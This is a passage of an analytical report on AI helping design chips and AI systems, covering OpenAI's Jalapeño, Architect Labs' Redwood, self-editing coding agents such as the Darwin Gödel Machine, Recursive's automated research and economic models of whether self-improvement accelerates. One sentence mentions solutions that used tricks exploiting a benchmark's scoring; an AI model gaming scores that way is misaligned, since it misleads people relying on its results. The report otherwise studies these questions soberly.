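The nine- and sixteen-month figures fit together if they have different starting points. ServeTheHome reports that the nine months began with the first RTL, whereas SemiAnalysis starts counting when OpenAI began hiring the team and designing the chip. The dates are then roughly these:

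| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI starts hiring and design work |
| Late 2024 | The team has a concept for the architecture |
| About February 2025 | The team writes the first RTL |
| November 2025 | Tape-out |
| First half of 2026 | Chips run models in the laboratory |
| August 2026 | OpenAI publishes benchmark results |
| End of 2026 | OpenAI plans to start using the chip in data centres |
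| 2027 | Production increases, with most chips due late in the year |

The February date is nine months before tape-out and matches the report that OpenAI's models joined the work in early 2025. So the nine months cover the period when AI could help most with the circuits, but leave out about seven months in which people decided what kind of chip to build. One line in OpenAI's announcement gives the nine months as the time from design "to production", but large-scale production will come much later.

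Estimates of the time saved depend on how long a normal project takes. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* puts the usual time to design such a chip from scratch at 18 to 24 months. Ricursive Intelligence, a chip-design start-up, and its investors usually say two to three years. The estimated saving for Jalapeño ranges from two months, if 16 months is compared with 18, to 27 months, if nine is compared with 36.

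Even a reliable figure for the time saved wouldn't show how much of it was due to AI. OpenAI also credits Broadcom's expertise and close cooperation between its own hardware and software teams. Broadcom reuses circuit designs from one customer's chip in the next, which Tom's Hardware considers another way to save time. Shan and colleagues take the short schedule as evidence that AI accelerates chip design, but they also mention OpenAI's heavy spending, practical design choices and strong team. Jalapeño was OpenAI's first chip, so the team has no earlier project to compare it with.

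A convincing test would need a similar chip that a similar team designed without AI. Jalapeño's successor won't provide one, because the team will have more experience and can reuse much of the first design. Companies could at least measure AI's effect on individual tasks, for example by giving half of the blocks to engineers with agents and half to engineers without. AI may also have contributed partly to the chip's quality instead of the speed of its design. If agents find a smaller multiplier in a day and the team spends the remaining weeks improving something else, the chip gets better but the tape-out date doesn't move.

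### From tape-out to data centres

The published test results came nine months after tape-out, which came nine months after the first RTL. The team could not test the chips until the factory had made them and connected them to their memory. SemiAnalysis reports that by August the team had worked with real chips for only three months, which implies a wait of about six months. According to OpenAI's timeline, Codex was running on the chip in early 2026, so the wait may have been shorter.

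OpenAI had also sent a revised version to the factory by August, which should do about 25% more work per watt than the one in the benchmark tests. An engineer can load a better kernel onto a chip in moments, but a better circuit requires new silicon and more testing.

Nvidia's Rubin shows how much happens after a chip's design is finished. Nvidia completed the same tape-out step in October 2025, a month before OpenAI. By August 2026, Nvidia was starting to ship Rubin systems to customers, while OpenAI had only engineering samples. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* reports that OpenAI expected to have a limited number of systems in place in 2026 and more in 2027.

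According to Shan and colleagues, OpenAI's next goal is 100 megawatts of Jalapeño systems. Each group of 128 chips and their host computers uses about 160 kilowatts, so the goal would take about 80,000 chips, or somewhat fewer after allowing for cooling. The analysts expect the main difficulties to be making that many chips and running data centres full of them reliably. Electricity is also scarce, which is why OpenAI cares so much about work per watt. Better circuits help with the power shortage but not with building the data centres.

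### Architect Labs' Redwood

In August 2026 a start-up called Architect Labs claimed that its AI system had designed and verified an entire AI chip, Redwood, in under two weeks. The chip is for robots, drones and other devices with limited power. Two human architects wrote a specification of the workload and the chip's main features. The AI system then produced the RTL, tests, mathematical proofs, firmware and kernels. According to the company's paper, *Redwood* (2026), nobody intervened below the level of the specification.

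Redwood runs on an FPGA, the kind of reprogrammable chip that Thompson used for his evolved circuit. In the third week, the team had it running Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model from Alibaba, and it has since run models with billions of parameters. 半导体行业观察's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款！* reports that the system can regenerate the design, verify it and load it onto the FPGA within 48 hours of a change to the specification.

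This is much stronger evidence than RTL that has run only in a simulator. It also suggests that AI can already do most of the detailed work on a moderately complex design. But the two weeks seem to exclude the time architects spent writing the specification. Architect Labs' chief executive, Ebrahim Hussain, compares the project with normal chip development, which takes roughly a hundred specialists a year or more. That comparison is too generous, because a normal project ends with a manufactured chip.

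Redwood's advertised performance is a projection. According to R&D World, Architect Labs measured the FPGA version, which runs at 250 megahertz, and used the results to estimate how the design would perform if Samsung made it with an 8-nanometre process. It then compared this estimate with measurements of Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots. The projected chip would have 1.75 times the Nvidia device's output and use a little over half the power.

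An FPGA can show that a circuit's logic is correct, but it doesn't test the layout, full-speed timing or power use of the final silicon. These can go badly wrong, and the Redwood paper cites an industry figure that only 14% of chip projects work the first time they come back from the factory. The company reports that its tests exercised at least 95% of the code in every block and found no faults in the hardware, which is encouraging, but Peddie, in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, described the project in September as "a prototype and a projection". Apparently, no one had publicly reported a tape-out by early December 2026.

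Nvidia has announced a successor to the Jetson Orin Nano for the first half of 2027, with twice the inference performance of the current model. If Architect Labs manufactures Redwood, buyers may compare it with the newer device.

Another project has sent a much smaller design to the factory. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person, working evenings and weekends, directed a group of AI agents that built a verified system from the application down to the chip. The project went from an empty code repository to tape-out in five weeks, using a shared production run in which many small designs split the cost. It shows that AI agents can help an individual take a small design to tape-out, but it doesn't settle whether Redwood would work, because a shared run is much cheaper and less demanding than making a chip like Redwood would be.

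Architect Labs also reports a small improvement loop, in which a Qwen model running on Redwood found ways to improve the accelerator's timing and kernels, and the company used them in designing the next version. The loop is quick because an FPGA can be reprogrammed without manufacturing a new chip. According to 芯智讯's *20岁辍学生用AI两周造芯，性能超英伟达Orin，获1.6亿融资* (2026), Hussain told Business Insider that this was still at a very early stage. Redwood could not have run the AI system that created its first version, so a model running on it has so far only suggested changes to an existing design.

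### Ricursive Intelligence and Ripple-65B

Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who led the AlphaChip work, founded Ricursive Intelligence to automate the entire chip design process. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence*, an investor's account, describes a plan that covers architecture, RTL, verification and layout. The founders told Fudzilla that full automation would let any technology company design a new chip in a few days. Mirhoseini expects "a proliferation of custom silicon", with companies ordering specialized chips for jobs that now run on general-purpose ones.

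Ricursive also wants to design chips and language models together. A better model would design a better chip, the company would fit the next model to that chip, and the cycle would repeat. This could help more than improving a chip for a fixed model, because the chip and the model can each change to suit the other. For example, if a calculation runs poorly on the hardware, engineers could add a circuit for it or choose a model that doesn't need it.

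In November 2026 Ricursive Intelligence released Ripple-65B Preview, a language model with 65 billion parameters and freely available weights. It is a general-purpose version of the private model that runs the company's chip-design platform. On TerminalBench 2.1, a test of coding agents, it scored 80.5, slightly above the 80.1 of Reflection's Beam, an American model almost eight times its size. Ricursive's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* puts the full cost of research and training at $32 million, which it estimates is a tenth of what Beam cost.

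Ripple shows that a small company can train a strong coding model at a modest cost. That helps Ricursive's plan, since RTL is code and a chip-design agent also has to operate software tools. But the release includes no chip or circuit, and no score on a chip-design task. A model that is good at ordinary programming may be poor at meeting timing limits or choosing an architecture.

Ricursive also designed Ripple to train and run efficiently on Nvidia's existing hardware, giving it a simpler structure than many rival models and a shape that suits Nvidia's processors. This shows that Ricursive can fit a model to a chip. The company has not yet reported doing the harder part of its plan, which is to have the model design a better chip and then train the model's successor on that chip.

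### The working parts of the loop

The feedback loop works best in software, where engineers can use each improvement as soon as it passes the tests. OpenAI's models, for example, write faster kernels for a chip that runs OpenAI's models. But the chip doesn't change, so this kind of progress must slow as the kernels approach the limits of the hardware.

Models have also improved circuits that now work in Jalapeño's silicon, and AMD has sent a chip with some of the models' changes to be manufactured. For the loop to continue, these chips have to help produce their successors. Google has come closest, since it already uses AlphaChip and AlphaEvolve to help design its TPUs. Shan and colleagues point out that OpenAI's models ran on Nvidia's processors while helping to design Jalapeño. Jalapeño isn't designed for training, so OpenAI will also keep depending on Nvidia and other suppliers to create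 new models. However, Jalapeño can help by running design agents more cheaply.

Other parts of the loop are only plans. Uko (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design* that the two companies have agreed to develop a model that operates Synopsys's design software. OpenAI describes its chips as part of a "flywheel", in which cheaper computing leads to better models, more revenue and then better chips. Its second-generation chip was "deep in development" in August 2026, before any Jalapeño systems had entered service, so most of the AI help with it must have come from models running on other hardware.

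Models running on Jalapeño could help design OpenAI's next chip from the beginning if work on it started in early 2027. On Jalapeño's schedule, that chip would reach tape-out after about 16 months and its first data centre about 13 months later, in mid-2029.

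## Automated search applied to AI systems themselves, 2017 to 2026

Researchers can often test a change to a neural network, or to the software around it, within hours, whereas chip designers wait months for a factory to make each new design. An improvement loop could therefore run much faster for AI systems than for chips. AlphaEvolve produced one small gain of this kind by cutting Gemini's training time by 1%.

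A loop is closed only if the improved product does the designing in the next round, and does it better than its predecessor would have. Progress accelerates only if this cycle repeats and the gains don't shrink from round to round. Many automated searches for better AI don't meet the first condition, because the networks they improve can't design anything.

### Evolving image classifiers

In 2017 Google researchers used reinforcement learning to train one neural network to design others for classifying images. *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) applied an evolutionary algorithm to the same search space.

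Each network in this space is a stack of repeated modules called cells. People had fixed the layout of the stack, and the search chose only the contents of two kinds of cell. A cell has five steps. Each step takes two earlier results, applies one of eight standard operations to each, and adds the two outputs. There are about 3 × 10^29 ways to fill in both cells, although many describe the same network.

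The search works like this:

1. The program trains 100 networks with random cells and measures their accuracy on images they were not trained on.
2. It picks 25 networks from this population at random, and the most accurate of them becomes the parent.
3. It copies the parent's design and usually makes one random change, either replacing an operation or taking an input from a different place.
4. It trains the new network from scratch, measures its accuracy and adds it to the population.
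5. It removes the oldest network, even if that network is the best, and returns to the second step.

The main innovation was to remove the oldest network instead of the worst. Training involves chance, so a mediocre design sometimes gets a high score. If the program kept the best networks indefinitely, a lucky one could keep producing offspring for the whole run. Because every network is eventually removed, a design survives only if its descendants also score well when the program trains them from scratch.

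Real and colleagues searched for network designs using evolution, reinforcement learning and random search, running each method five times. Each run trained 20,000 networks on 450 graphics processors over about a week, or nearly four processor-hours per network. Evolution improved fastest at first. Reinforcement learning had reached similar accuracy by the end, but its networks needed more computation to run. The researchers then enlarged the best evolved design by hand, and it set a record accuracy of 83.9% on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test.

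Random search did worse than both other methods in this study, but it proved hard to beat in later ones. In 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that random search did at least as well as a leading architecture-search method on two standard tasks. This is probably because people had already done most of the design. If every candidate combines proven operations in a proven layout, even a random one usually works fairly well, so a more sophisticated search can't improve the results much.

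### AutoML-Zero and Primer

AutoML-Zero, which Google researchers published in 2020, removed most of those human-made parts. It evolved whole learning algorithms, starting from empty programs. Each program had three parts, which set up its memory, made a prediction and learned from the correct answer. The search built these parts only from basic mathematical operations, such as multiplying two matrices, and used the same rule of removing the oldest candidate.

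The search rediscovered a two-layer neural network and backpropagation, the standard method of training one. On small image-classification tasks, it also found refinements that researchers already used, such as averaging a network's weights over the course of training. Good programs are extremely rare in the search space, so evolution beat random search by a wide margin. But with less help from people, the search mainly recovered known techniques, and its algorithms were simple by the standards of 2020.

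Primer, from Google in 2021, started instead from the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all language models, and searched for changes to its basic operations. Two simple changes produced most of the benefit: squaring the output of one common function, and adding a small convolution to the attention mechanism to mix information from neighbouring words. Primer reported that a model with 500 million parameters needed about a quarter of the usual training computation to reach the same quality, and one with 1.9 billion needed about a third.

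These are large savings, and the squared function later became part of the code for a well-known contest in training small language models quickly, though people added it, not an automated system. A language model of 2021 could not have run the next architecture search, so Primer's improvements reduced the compute needed to train later models but did not improve the search itself.

Language models now propose architectures too. Ninzaverse's newsletter *Can AI actually improve itself* describes ASI-Evolve, a system that generated 1,350 variants of an existing design in 1,773 rounds. Of these, 105 (about 8%) beat the original, and the best was 0.97 points ahead on average. The designer itself stayed the same during this search for better networks.

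### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

In the 2000s the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a hypothetical program called a Gödel machine, which rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced these proofs with tests.

Their system evolves coding agents. A coding agent consists of a language model and a surrounding program, often called a harness or scaffold, that gives the model instructions and tools. The evolution works as follows:

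1. An archive starts with one simple agent, which can run commands and edit files.
2. The program chooses a parent from the archive. It favours agents that score well and those that have few working offspring so far, but every agent has some chance.
3. The parent examines the records of its own test results and proposes a feature that might help.
4. It adds the feature to its own code, which creates a new agent.
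5. The program tests the new agent on programming tasks. It begins with ten tasks and moves on to more only if the agent does well.
6. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The last rule matters because a feature that brings no immediate benefit may become useful after a later change.

Each experiment created 80 new agents. On SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python software projects, the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools, better handling of long inputs and a step for reviewing proposed solutions.

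The underlying language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same from the first agent to the last. It did all the self-editing, and evolution changed only how the surrounding program used it. Anthropic had reported 49% on SWE-bench with the same model and a simple scaffold that its engineers wrote. The two tests did not use exactly the same tasks, but the comparison suggests that the evolved agent roughly matched good human work after a deliberately weak start.

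### Removing self-editing or the archive

Zhang and colleagues repeated the SWE-bench experiment with two versions of the system, each missing one part. In one version, the original agent made all the changes, so improved agents never designed new ones. The other had no archive, so each agent could build only on the most recent version.

| Version | Best SWE-bench score | Gain over the first agent |
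|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 30 points |
| Original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 19 points |
| No archive | 23.0% | 3 points |

The second version is the right control for a closed loop because its designer never improves. It still gained 19 points, so nearly two thirds of the full system's improvement did not require better designers. The other 11 points are evidence that improved agents were also better at improving agents. Removing the archive reduced the gain much more than keeping the designer fixed did.

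A full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, or $275 for each new agent. Repeating the experiment enough times to rule out luck is therefore expensive.

The case for self-improvement also rests on an assumption, stated by Zhang and colleagues, that agents that score better on coding tests will be better at editing their own code. This is reasonable because both are programming tasks. But in the Polyglot experiment, the agents used one language model, o3-mini, to take the test and another, Claude, to edit themselves. A change that suited o3-mini could therefore raise the score without helping Claude make the next edit.

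The 80 new agents form a branching tree in which many are siblings, so the line from the first agent to the best one contains fewer than 80 rounds of improvement. Over several generations, agents modified their own code to produce new agents, but the language model, the tests and the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed.

### Later self-editing agents

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two newer systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, that can also change the procedure by which they modify themselves. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) places among the Darwin Gödel Machine's successors, chooses parents by trying to estimate how good an agent's whole line of descendants will be. This is a better basis for choosing parents than the agent's own test score, because an agent that programs well doesn't always produce good descendants.

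None of this guarantees that improvement will continue. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *who evaluates the evaluator*, write from experience that self-improving systems tend to get better for a while "before ultimately plateauing". One cause is that the evaluator can no longer distinguish a better agent from a good one, which leaves the search with nothing to guide it. The same researchers, at Cambridge, Nvidia and elsewhere, have developed a method to get past this plateau. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) reports that the method may also reduce the cost of computing. The name "Red Queen" refers to evolutionary arms races like those Toffoli described.

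Some of the gains are now in cost instead of ability. In *SoL-Pi*, Han (2026) ran an automated search for improvements to Pi, an existing agent harness, and kept four changes. On 51 tasks, the new version performed about as well as Pi but used 45% to 49% fewer tokens, the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes, and cost about a third less. If the saving carried over to the search itself, the same budget would pay for about one and a half times as many experiments, which would help the next round even without a more capable agent.

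Other developers train the language model to search better. *Frontis-MA1* describes a 35-billion-parameter model for machine-learning engineering and an accompanying search framework. On scientific tasks not used in development, replacing the ordinary model with the trained one raised the share of tasks on which the system matched the best known result from 50% to 70%. Replacing only the framework raised it from 20% to 50%. A system that edits only its scaffold therefore misses the gains available from training its model.

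### Recursive's automated research system

Recursive Superintelligence is a start-up that wants to build AI that improves itself. Its chief executive is Richard Socher, formerly chief scientist at Salesforce. Four of its employees worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine, according to *Recursive Superintelligence*, an account by the investor GV.

The company's system, which it calls the Eureka Machine, proposes an idea for improving an AI model, implements it, runs an experiment and uses the result to choose the next one. It follows many lines of research at once and combines those that work. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) gives results on three tasks:

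| Task | Previous best | Recursive's system |
|---|---|---|
| Train the best small language model in five minutes (bits per byte, lower is better) | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
| Train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds |
| Speed up 235 kernels (1.0 is the estimated limit) | 0.699 | 0.754 |

The first task has the strongest baseline, because several dozen people and hundreds of their agents had been working on it together. Before the comparison, Recursive stripped the community's best solution of some minor tricks that exploited the scoring, then averaged its results over ten runs. The community's solution needed about 1.3 times as much training time as Recursive's to reach the same quality. Recursive's solution combined many changes to the architecture, training method and software settings.

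The system also started over from a plain, unoptimised model and improved it from 1.059 to 0.9344, again beating the community. The company notes that this doesn't prove the system discovered the techniques independently, because its language models' training data may have included descriptions of them.

On the second task, which many people had already worked on, the gain was less than 3%. Recursive chose all three tasks partly because they have quick experiments and clear scores. A language model trained for five minutes can't do research, so none of these products could take over as the designer. In his talk *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, which has the same title as the company's report, Socher (2026) himself distinguishes a truly self-improving research system from short optimisation runs like these.

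### How fast the gains shrink on one task

Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* shows how progress slows within a single search. The company tested agents built on 18 language models, in 153 runs, on another task in training a small model faster. The best agent, using Claude Fable 5, closed 81.7% of the gap between the starting point and the human record in 8.7 days. The published scores imply that it closed about 41% in the first 24 hours, so the remaining 7.7 days brought only about as much progress as the first day. An agent using GPT-5.6 Sol closed about 19% of the gap in one day and 36% in six days.

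This slowdown is normal when neither the agent nor the task changes, because the agent finds the easy improvements first. A closed loop could counteract it by improving the agent as further gains get harder to find. Stronger language models did get further here. Claude Opus 4.8 closed 39% of the gap, Opus 5 closed 54% and Fable 5 closed 82%. But those models came from large companies' research, not from the runs.

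No agent matched the human record. More broadly, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes from early evidence on a test called InnovationEval that AI cannot yet do AI research by itself.

### Flint, a model built with automated research

In October 2026 Recursive released Flint, a coding model that runs on a laptop. It is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that only some of its parameters work on each token. Recursive's *Introducing Flint* reports that a small team working with AI agents needed less than four months to create it, and that the Eureka Machine helped with nearly every part:

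- **Architecture.** The starting design had 35 billion parameters, with 3 billion active per token. After trying other configurations, the system arrived at 40 billion, with 2.5 billion active. A laptop therefore reads fewer parameters for each token, which makes the model faster.
- **Compression.** The system found a way to store the model's numbers with fewer bits, including those in the output layer, which engineers usually leave at higher precision. A short extra round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy, in nearly half as many steps as the company's standard method. The compressed version scores within 0.7 points of the original.
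- **Kernels.** The system wrote specialised kernels for Apple and Nvidia chips.

Constantin (2026), in *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI*, reports that compression made the model 71% smaller. At 16 bits per parameter, the model's 40 billion parameters take up about 80 gigabytes, so the compressed version needs around 23 gigabytes and fits in a good laptop's memory. In Nvidia's tests on its own machines, the new code made Flint 55% faster. That figure is useful because it isolates the new code's effect and comes from outside the company that developed Flint, although Nvidia has an interest in promoting its hardware.

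Flint also does well on programming tests. 杨 (2026) reports in *田渊栋创业后首个模型Flint发布*, a Chinese news article, that it scored 89.7% on SWE-bench Pro v2, a harder version of the test that the Darwin Gödel Machine used. By Recursive's measurements, it beats all mixture-of-experts models with fewer than 50 billion parameters on programming tasks that require an agent.

It is harder to tell how much automation contributed. "Helped" could mean anything from making a minor suggestion to doing the whole job, and no second team built a similar model by ordinary methods for comparison. Four months is fast for a small company, but the team also had experienced researchers and substantial computing power. Amazon's *Recursive signs 410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI* announced the supply deal in July.

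Recursive wants a research process "that improves with each model it produces", and Flint, which the company calls its starting point, completes at most the first round of that loop. Flint is designed for speed on a laptop, and the company advises users to break complex work into smaller tasks because it may need more guidance than larger models. It is therefore an unlikely choice to direct the next research project, though it could still be useful for cheap, routine programming within one. When the company announced the Amazon deal, it still described the closed loop conditionally, saying "If we can close that loop properly".

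### Changing a network from the inside

Recursive's system runs complete experiments and compares the results. Other researchers let an agent look inside a network and alter it directly. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra edit the learned numbers, or weights, of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, without the usual training. Astra found a fault that made the small model repeat itself endlessly while reasoning, and corrected it by changing roughly 130,000 weights, or 0.016% of the total. The model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

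The gain was large because the fault was severe, and Qwen's developers had already warned about it. Astra probably restored ability that the small model had but could not use. Astra was also a very strong model repairing a weak one, which is much easier than improving a model as capable as itself.

In ordinary training, people fix the architecture, data and training method in advance, and only the weights change. *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026), from the company doubleAI, describes an agent that examines a network during training, works out what the network is failing to learn, and can change any of these. The agent's most unusual tool is the "code layer", a small program that it writes and inserts into the network as an extra layer. Ordinary training then adjusts the rest of the network, including how much it relies on the new layer.

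Programs and neural networks have different strengths. A network picks up statistical patterns that nobody could write down, but it often learns shortcuts that work only on its training examples. A program applies the same rule to every input. In one experiment, doubleAI trained a network to carry out classical algorithms, such as sorting, on inputs of certain sizes. The network failed on sizes in between, even after twice as much training. With code layers added during training, accuracy on those sizes rose from 33% to 79%.

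Doubling the training is a good control because it rules out the possibility that the network just needed more time. But algorithmic tasks suit this method best, because a short program can solve them exactly, and the result doesn't show whether code layers help as much with ordinary language. In another experiment, doubleAI found that adding layers during training gave different results from putting the same layers in at the start. An agent may therefore need to monitor the whole run, which would take a lot of compute for a large model.

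In the experiment closest to a closed loop, the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was both the agent and the model it worked on. It used a code layer that reads its own internal states, and its accuracy on two 2026 mathematics competitions rose from 64% to 71%. The experiment changed the computation inside the language model, which the Darwin Gödel Machine does not do. The gain is modest, at roughly four more correct answers if the competitions had about 60 questions between them.

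Those scores compare the original DeepSeek with one altered version on mathematics, not on redesigning networks. A better test would be to have both versions improve the same new model, with the same computing budget, and compare how useful their changes were. If the altered version won, it could design its own successor, and the researchers could repeat the comparison to see whether its lead grew or shrank.

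## Does each round of improvement speed up the next?

Self-improving AI systems have completed too few rounds to show whether the gains grow or shrink. Computer chips have a much longer record, so the debate began with them. In 2026, outside researchers also measured the pace of progress inside a leading AI company.

### Kurzweil's law and the cost of Moore's law

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known claim that technology speeds itself up. In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he argued that each generation of technology provides better tools for making the next, so the rate of exponential growth itself rises. He estimated that the computing speed a given sum could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He expected the twenty-first century to produce roughly 20,000 years of progress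 at the 2001 rate.

Shorter doubling times don't show that better tools were the cause, because the number of people working on computers was growing too. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covers an earlier version of the paper, puts the fall in the chip industry's research productivity at about 6.8% a year. Moore's law continued because companies hired researchers fast enough to make up for the decline, and Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in many other industries.

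This is strong evidence that improvements get harder to find, but it doesn't rule out acceleration. Doubling every two years for four decades adds up to 20 doublings of density, while an 18-fold increase in researchers is slightly more than four doublings. Each doubling of research effort therefore accompanied nearly five doublings of density.

Chips improved much faster than the research workforce grew; the workforce grew only about 7% a year. Better chips helped engineers design the next chips, but they did not increase the number of engineers. If programs running on the chips could do all the research, the amount of research could grow as fast as the chips improved.

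### The condition for acceleration

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes this kind of loop with r, the number of times a technology's performance doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. The measure uses cumulative research because technology builds on all the work done so far. The history of chip density implies an r of about 5.

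If A is the level of the technology and C is cumulative research, then A = C^r. Now suppose that AI does all the research, and that the amount it does per year grows in proportion to A. With suitable units,

dC/dt = A = C^r

To double A, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Once A has doubled, research goes twice as fast. The next doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r)/2, or 2^((1−r)/r), times as long as the last.

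If r is 2, for example, doubling the technology takes 41% more cumulative research. The next doubling needs 1.41 times as much new research as the last, but research is twice as fast, so it takes 0.71 times as long. If r is 0.5, each doubling needs four times as much new research as the last, so it takes twice as long even though research is twice as fast.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a year |
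|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1,023 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 years |
| 2.0 | 0.71 | 3.3 years |

Small errors in r matter a great deal when r is close to 1. Raising r from 0.8 to 1.2 cuts the time for ten doublings by three quarters.

The formula can't hold forever, because r must drop below 1 as the technology approaches physical limits.

A loop can also stop accelerating for other reasons. Davidson and colleagues give the example of world population, whose successive doublings from 200 million took about 1,100, 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people grew more food and found better ways to grow it, and the food supported still more people. But in the 25 years after 2000 the population grew by only about a third, largely because people chose to have smaller families.

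The derivation also assumes that doubling the technology doubles the rate of research. This is a version of the proportionality thesis, which Chalmers considered the weakest part of Good's argument. If the rate of research grew only with the square root of A, r would have to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate.

Progress can become faster without continuing to accelerate. If automating research tripled the pace of progress and the pace then stayed constant, new technology would arrive much sooner, but no round of improvement would speed up the next.

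### Software, chip design and chip factories

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three loops through which AI could improve AI. They expect AI to automate software research first, because that work is done entirely on computers, and chip factories last.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Estimated r | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself |
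|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research on algorithms, data and training | About three months to train a new model | 1.2 (range 0.4 to 3.6) | 50% |
| Chip technology | Research and design at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Many months to make new chips in quantity | About 4 | 65% |
| Chip production | Building and running chip factories, including mining the materials | Years to build a factory | Above 1 | 80% |

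The software estimate starts from the history of specific programs. The research group Epoch AI found an r of about 1.4 for training image classifiers, 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for a standard type of optimisation and 3.5 for general problem solvers. These figures measure only how much less computing a program needs for the same result. Better software can also do new things, which raises the estimate, while a shortage of computing power for experiments lowers it. In the resulting range, each doubling takes between 0.6 and 2.8 times as long as the last, so it is unclear from this evidence whether the software loop would accelerate.

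For chip technology, Davidson and colleagues start with a historical r of about 5. They reduce it to 3 because only about 60% of the research input was human thought, the part AI would supply. They then double it to 6 because better chips also make it possible to train more capable models, and lower it to 4 because improvements get harder to find. The doubling is a rough judgement, but the case for acceleration doesn't depend on it, since the same steps without it would give about 2.

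The argument about factories doesn't use historical data in the same way. If robots could do all the work, twice as many robots could build twice as many factories and robots, which gives an r of 1. Any improvement in the robots' design would raise r above 1, while scarce materials would lower it. No existing industry comes close to building itself this way, so the 80% figure is a judgement about hypothetical machines.

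Running several loops together makes acceleration more likely, because their r values add. Davidson and colleagues put the chance at 75% for software and chip technology combined, and at 90% for all three loops. They call their work a rough research note, and their estimates leave out regulation and conflict.

The formula for r also ignores the delay between finding an improvement and using it in research. The loops most likely to accelerate have the longest delays. A factory can start making a new chip design within weeks, but at Nvidia's recent rate of growth it would take about a year to make as many chips as already exist. OpenAI plans to take about 13 months to get its Jalapeño chip from tape-out to the first data centre. However high r is, the time needed to make and install new chips limits how fast a loop that depends on them can run, unless AI shortens that time too.

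A software loop could accelerate and then run out of improvements before the slower loops start. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find plausible, software becomes about a thousand times more efficient before its improvement slows, and further progress has to wait for new chips and factories.

### Computing power for experiments

The main objection to a fast software loop is that AI research requires experiments as well as ideas. A company with a million AI researchers and no spare processors couldn't find out which of their ideas worked.

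How serious this is depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula for the total research effort F that a company gets from research computing K and labour L:

F = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

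Here γ is the weight given to computing. Suppose both inputs have equal weight and start at 1, and AI then increases labour tenfold while computing stays the same. Research effort rises to 4.3 if σ is 2, to 3.2 as σ approaches 1, and to only 1.8 if σ is 0.5. With σ at 0.5, even unlimited labour could at most double research effort, because experiments would limit it.

When σ is below 1, the software loop can accelerate by itself only if improvements get easier to find as the technology advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, and Bloom and colleagues found that improvements got harder to find in many industries. When σ is above 1, the loop accelerates under the usual condition that r is greater than 1.

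To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies respond to such a change by using far more computing per researcher, computing and researchers are good substitutes. They estimated σ at 2.58, which would allow the loop to accelerate.

A second version of the model counted experiments near the size of the company's largest models instead of raw computing. As those models grew, the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. The estimate of σ was −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

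Neither result is reliable. Both come from only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct record of research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training, a ratio one news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this assumption makes the number of large experiments the same for every company and year. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

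Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, reply that there may be ways around long training runs and experiments that need a lot of computing. Researchers can choose experiments more carefully or test ideas on small models first. If a test at a thousandth of full size is informative, they can run a thousand tests with the computing that one full-size experiment needs. Some improvements need no large experiment. A program can check and time a new kernel, such as the one AlphaEvolve found for training Gemini, without training a whole model.

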